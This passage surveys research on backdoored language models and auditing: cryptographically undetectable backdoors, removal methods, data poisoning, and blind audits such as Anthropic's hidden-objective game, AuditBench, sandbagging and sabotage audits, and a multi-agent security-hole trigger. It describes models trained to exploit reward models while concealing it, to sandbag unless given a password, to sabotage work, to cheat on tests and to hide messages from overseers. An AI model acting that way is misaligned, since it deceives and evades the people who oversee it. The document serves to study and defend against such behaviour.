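Better measurements might solve some of these problems, but cryptography sets a limit they cannot overcome. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish such classifiers from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the client is allowed to see.

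The first result applies to any classifier, provided the client can only submit inputs and read the answers. Like most of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the network, and if part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker determines the output. Testing won't reveal the checker, because finding an input that activates it would require forging a signature.

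A client who can also read the weights may well notice the checker, since the construction does not hide it, but still cannot find an input that activates it. This makes the trigger far harder to recover than in the two-word gate, where anyone who found the hidden unit could read the trigger words from its incoming weights. An auditor who found the checker could force its output by hand and see what it does, but would still not have a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights for a similar purpose.

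In the second result, the client sees everything, including the weights and training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. The main example has one hidden layer of cosine units:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left( \sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i)\big) \right).$$

An honest trainer draws the weights $g_i$ at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer does the same on the same data, but draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a secret direction $k$ for which $\langle g_i, k \rangle$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum and the answer.

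To anyone without $k$, these weights look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that telling the two apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, assuming that a certain kind of sparse pattern is hard to find in random data. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient circuit search could reliably identify either backdoor without the key, because the same search would distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones and so solve one of the problems.

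Language models differ greatly from these networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas a pretrained model has fixed weights with no such distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept because, in most networks, training changes the random starting weights, which might destroy the backdoor.

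*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended this result to language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it computes. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, this technique is still impractical. Khilar cites a proof by Bogdanov and colleagues that backdoors in one class of deep networks can be undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power.

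### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, a user can pick a random number $u$, run the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then run it again to add the two results. Each attempt needs three correct answers, so it fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

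The same trick works against a backdoor because the attacker can corrupt the answer to a particular input, but not to most random ones. The paper proves that versions of this trick remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of several simple logical functions, including shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model. The assumptions are about the task, so they hold even if the attacker built the model.

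Adding random noise to the input, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives weaker protection. It works if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Otherwise, the attacker can corrupt the answers to all inputs near the chosen one, so that the model gives the same wrong answer for every noisy copy. The addition trick avoids this by querying the model on inputs far from the original, but it requires rewriting the original as a combination of random inputs. There is no obvious way to do this with a request for computer code, so the method is unlikely to help with language models soon.

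### Why ordinary poisoning is different

The attacker in the 2022 theorem chooses the network's random numbers or adds a component by hand. Someone who only poisons training data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such backdoors are probably not undetectable in their sense. Kaneko proves that if training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, the same procedure can teach a defender's model to recognise it from the same number of examples. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn therefore cannot enter a model through poisoned labels. The proof does not cover edited weights or poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised.

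Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. When the rule was that the number at one secret position had to be large, attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy and defenders' models with 85–93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than chance. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

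However, the defenders in this test received labelled triggers, which an auditor facing an unknown backdoor does not have. Kaneko's result therefore does not show that circuit search can find a poisoned backdoor without them. The 2022 theorem also does not explain why ACDC misses the two-word backdoor, whose hidden unit is inactive on the auditor's prompts but easy to see in the weights.

In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion method to find likely triggers, then labelled them by checking whether the model gave the planted reply. The backdoors required between one and ten strings to appear together. With one or two strings, these labels were as useful to the defender as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The training data included near misses that lacked some of the strings,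 which should have encouraged hard gates like the one in the two-word example. The search still worked, which suggests that ordinary poisoning tends to produce softer gates. The method required knowing the planted reply, but an auditor who can guess it could use the prompts the method finds to start activation patching or ACDC.

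## What blind audits show about the tools

Most of the results so far come from researchers who knew what they had planted. Even when a method did not use the trigger, they could adjust the method until it worked, and they could recognise the right answer in a long list of features. In a blind audit, the people or programs searching a model do not know what is planted in it. Qin's search for the astrology trigger was a small test of this kind, and larger audits compare tools by how often searchers succeed with each.

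These audits provide no direct evidence about automated circuit discovery, because no published account of them mentions a circuit method among the tools used in the blind search. The circuit benchmarks do test such methods, but they contain no planted backdoors. Many of the audited models also show their planted behaviour in ordinary conversation, so success on those models is not evidence that a tool can find a dormant trigger.

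### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, judged interpretability tools by whether they helped people discover planted bugs. They were responding to a limitation of most tools, which analyse how a model handles a given dataset and so cannot reveal a failure whose cause is missing from it. This limitation also affects circuit discovery.

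The team planted 12 trojans, another name for backdoors, in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the model classify any image as a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as a jellybean texture. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which made the model classify the photograph as a cicada. The patches and styles worked on 82–100% of test images, but the objects worked on only 31–43%.

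Nine tools then generated or selected images intended to reveal each trigger. For each tool, 100 people viewed the results and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single tool, and no tool worked for the visual-style triggers. TABOR, a successor to *Neural Cleanse*, was among the worst. People did best when they saw the output of all nine tools, but the improvement over the best single tool was not statistically significant.

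A real audit would be harder, because here the tools were given the payload and people had a list of eight candidate triggers that included the right one. An auditor with such a list could simply add each candidate to some images and see which one changed the classification.

One of the weaker approaches resembles a circuit search. Casper and colleagues ran ordinary images through the model, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time, and picked the ten neurons that most increased the payload class's score. Images that strongly activated these neurons were less helpful than images that strongly activated the payload's own output. The researchers attribute this to triggers usually activating a pattern across many neurons, and to the selected neurons also responding to many irrelevant things. Dormancy may also have contributed, since doubling an activation of zero changes nothing.

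Having the trigger in the data did not guarantee success either. Casper and colleagues used 16 other tools to identify which pixels had influenced the classification of images that contained a trigger patch. Most of these tools did little or no better than a simple edge detector at highlighting the patch.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described a blind audit of a language model. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Invented documents taught it that reward models favour certain odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes or urging people to vote. The model adopted these habits, including some that its training had never rewarded, and further training taught it to conceal why. Four teams of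 people investigated the model, and three discovered its objective, according to *AuditBench*, a later benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026).

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that directly questioning the model had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions, whereas methods using SAEs could recover the objective. Less direct prompting occasionally worked. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the reward-model biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a text about an AI assistant's strange behaviour.

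Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents equipped with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The team considered both the interpretability tools and the data search essential. But the team had also used this task to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

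Both of those tools had advantages that an outside auditor might not have. The training data included documents describing the reward-model biases, so searching the data could reveal them directly. The SAE in the original game was also trained on those documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, removed the second advantage by using a standard SAE on a copy of the game's model built from Llama 3.3 70B. They summed each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn across many prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active wherever the model acted on one of the biases, such as by adding needless decimal places or recommending films.

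But the researchers could recognise this feature because they already knew the objective. In the original Llama, the feature is active mostly on technical text such as chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on its usual meaning might well have ignored it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they do not know whether finding it would have helped a team win. The two indirect prompting methods, which had worked occasionally on the original model, almost never worked on the copy.

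Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also did a circuit study, though not a blind one, of a model based on the game's model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they drew attribution graphs for it after identifying features for the reward-model biases. The model tended to follow a poem with a second poem about having written it. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, 42% of the model's continuations told the user to call 911 in an emergency and 56% encouraged voting. Suppressing the features cut these to 6% and 0%.

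In the graph for the chocolate habit, by contrast, the bias features contributed only weakly to "chocolate", while features for herbs and other recipe ingredients contributed more strongly. Training had apparently taught the model a direct link from recipes to chocolate, alongside its general objective. That link behaves much like a backdoor with a semantic trigger, and someone who examined only the features for the hidden objective would have missed most of it. The researchers could draw the graph because they already had a prompt that produced the habit.

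Lindsey and colleagues were surprised to find that the bias features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, so an auditor could notice them on any chat prompt. The teams' success in the game is therefore not evidence that they could have found a trigger that stays dormant on ordinary prompts. The researchers warn that their method would quite likely miss important safety problems.

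### AuditBench

The game had only one model, and a tool that works on one model may fail on another. AuditBench has 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The team then trained all the models to imitate discreet answers so that they wouldn't confess, and also penalised some of them for confessing.

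The behaviours vary in how often they appear. One model flatters every user, and another becomes increasingly excited during a conversation. Other behaviours are conditional. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when the context suggests it is generating training data. These conditions are semantic triggers, though most are broad, and none is an arbitrary string.

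The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool, or 896 per tool. The table gives overall success rates for some of the tools.

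| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply someone else has begun, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
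| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools work only through the model's text. Five others use its internal activations: two kinds of steering, an SAE, a method that decodes middle layers into tokens, and a second model trained to describe activations in words. On models that had learned from documents and had not been penalised for confessing, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had been penalised, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with plain chat. The SAE helped little on any of the four kinds of model.

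One of the SAE's few successes was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with plain chat, and in 8 when the SAE was added. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

The feedback model more closely resembles a backdoor, since it behaves normally unless the user works at Anthropic. Plain chat rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that use activations helped. The tools that displayed activations all used the same 50 general questions. These presumably did not come from Anthropic staff, so any part of the model that detects such users could have stayed inactive.

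Having the model write the user's messages worked. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. When the anti-confession training used imitation alone, this succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts if the model had learned from documents and 14 of 16 if it had learned from conversations. The Microsoft scanner gets models to reveal their triggers in much the same way.

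The advantage of the text-based tools depends on how the team planted the behaviour. When the models had learned it from documents describing it, audits that had them complete raw text succeeded over 80% of the time, because the task matches the form of their training data. But an attacker has no reason to train a model on documents that describe the backdoor. On the models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat.

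### A useful tool in an agent's hands

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether the tools' output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that the agent used its tools poorly. When it had to write its own inputs for the raw text completion tool, it never called the tool in two thirds of its audits. It succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the tool reliably exposed when a helper model wrote the inputs. Agents also relied too heavily on Petri's reports. Those that read the reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to test hypotheses from the reports. Steering models towards honesty made them admit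 to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

Even good evidence does not always lead an auditor to the right explanation. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE gave the agent a close clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Circuit discovery would probably have the same problem, because a circuit with hundreds of edges is harder to interpret than a labeled feature. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a weak auditor compared with the models that inspected edited weights for Zeng and colleagues, so a stronger agent might make better use of the evidence.

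The benchmark's success rates do not show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model, because every model tested has one and the agent always makes ten guesses. The behaviours may also be weak in some versions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against the ordinary Qwen3-14B before using them. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it and clearly more often than the ordinary model did.

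A general interview can also miss a conditional behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tells its AI auditor that many planted behaviours appear only in certain tasks and cannot show up in answers to general questions. The interview therefore relies mainly on what the model says about itself. That could work for a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour, but a model poisoned with triggered examples may not give a useful description.

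### Audits with innocent models

Other audits include clean models, which makes it possible to count false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe one run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The red team trained two models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models with distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, using transcripts, prompting and probes for deception.

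The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, while calling all five harmless would have been right about three. Transcripts and prompting made the harmless models look suspicious, and the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the blue team classified two of the five correctly.

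The password works like a trigger in reverse. The model misbehaves by default, and the password restores its normal ability. The blue team could therefore observe the bad behaviour without the password, but still could not distinguish it from a real lack of ability. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the teams had learned the answers. They saw some promise in the SAEs but found no strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the result.

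An audit at Anthropic went better, partly because the sabotage was overt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and compared them with two benign models. The intended trigger was an Anthropic setting, but the models also sabotaged some other programming tasks. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and a researcher had two hours to review the results.

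The researcher identified all five models correctly, giving the three saboteurs probabilities above 97% and the two benign models probabilities below 50%. The automated summaries and scores alone exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

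### Naming the trigger

Audits can perform very differently at detecting a backdoor and at identifying its trigger. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to write secure code for a single user but to add a security hole whenever the prompt suggested that it was working among other AI agents. Such a prompt might include a statement that another agent had delegated the task or would use the result.

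The model reacts to prompts that imply other agents are involved, rather than to particular words. On programming tasks that were not in the training data, it inserted a security hole in none of 108 attempts when the prompt described a single agent, even if the prompt was full of multi-agent jargon. When the prompt described multiple agents, it inserted one almost every time, and it still did so in 105 of 108 attempts when told that a person would review the code. It also reacted to 98% of prompts that suggested other agents in ways it had not seen in training. A model trained on three kinds of cue instead of nine reacted to only 19% of these prompts, but it had also seen fewer examples.

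For the blind audit, a leading AI model examined 36 unlabelled examples from single-agent and multi-agent conditions. Wang and Mannby ran the audit ten times on the backdoored model and ten times on the original Qwen model, the clean control.

| Auditor's conclusion | Backdoored model | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy exists | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is a multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

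The yes-or-no verdict is nearly useless. At these rates, a "yes" raises an auditor's estimate of the chance of a backdoor only from 50% to about 53%. The named trigger is much more informative, and someone can check it without knowing the right answer by giving the model the same programming tasks with and without the trigger and comparing how often its code has security holes. For this model the difference would be close to 100 percentage points, while a trigger the auditor had imagined should make little difference.

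However, the sample already contained many triggered prompts, so the auditor did not have to find one. If only 1% of a model's prompts came from a multi-agent setting, a random sample of 36 would contain none about 70% of the time. The backdoor was also unusually easy to see because it was almost always on or off. The study has only one backdoored model and one control. The control had received no fine-tuning, so the test does not show how the auditor would judge a model trained on the same tasks without the security holes.

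The approach is still promising for conditions that an auditor can think of in advance, such as the user's employer, the date or the presence of other agents. An auditor can vary these systematically without access to the model's internals. This would also supply the matched prompts that circuit discovery lacks, because each pair contains the same task and differs only in its setting. The single-agent prompts with multi-agent jargon would make especially good corrupted prompts, much like the invented Latin phrases in the Gaperon study.
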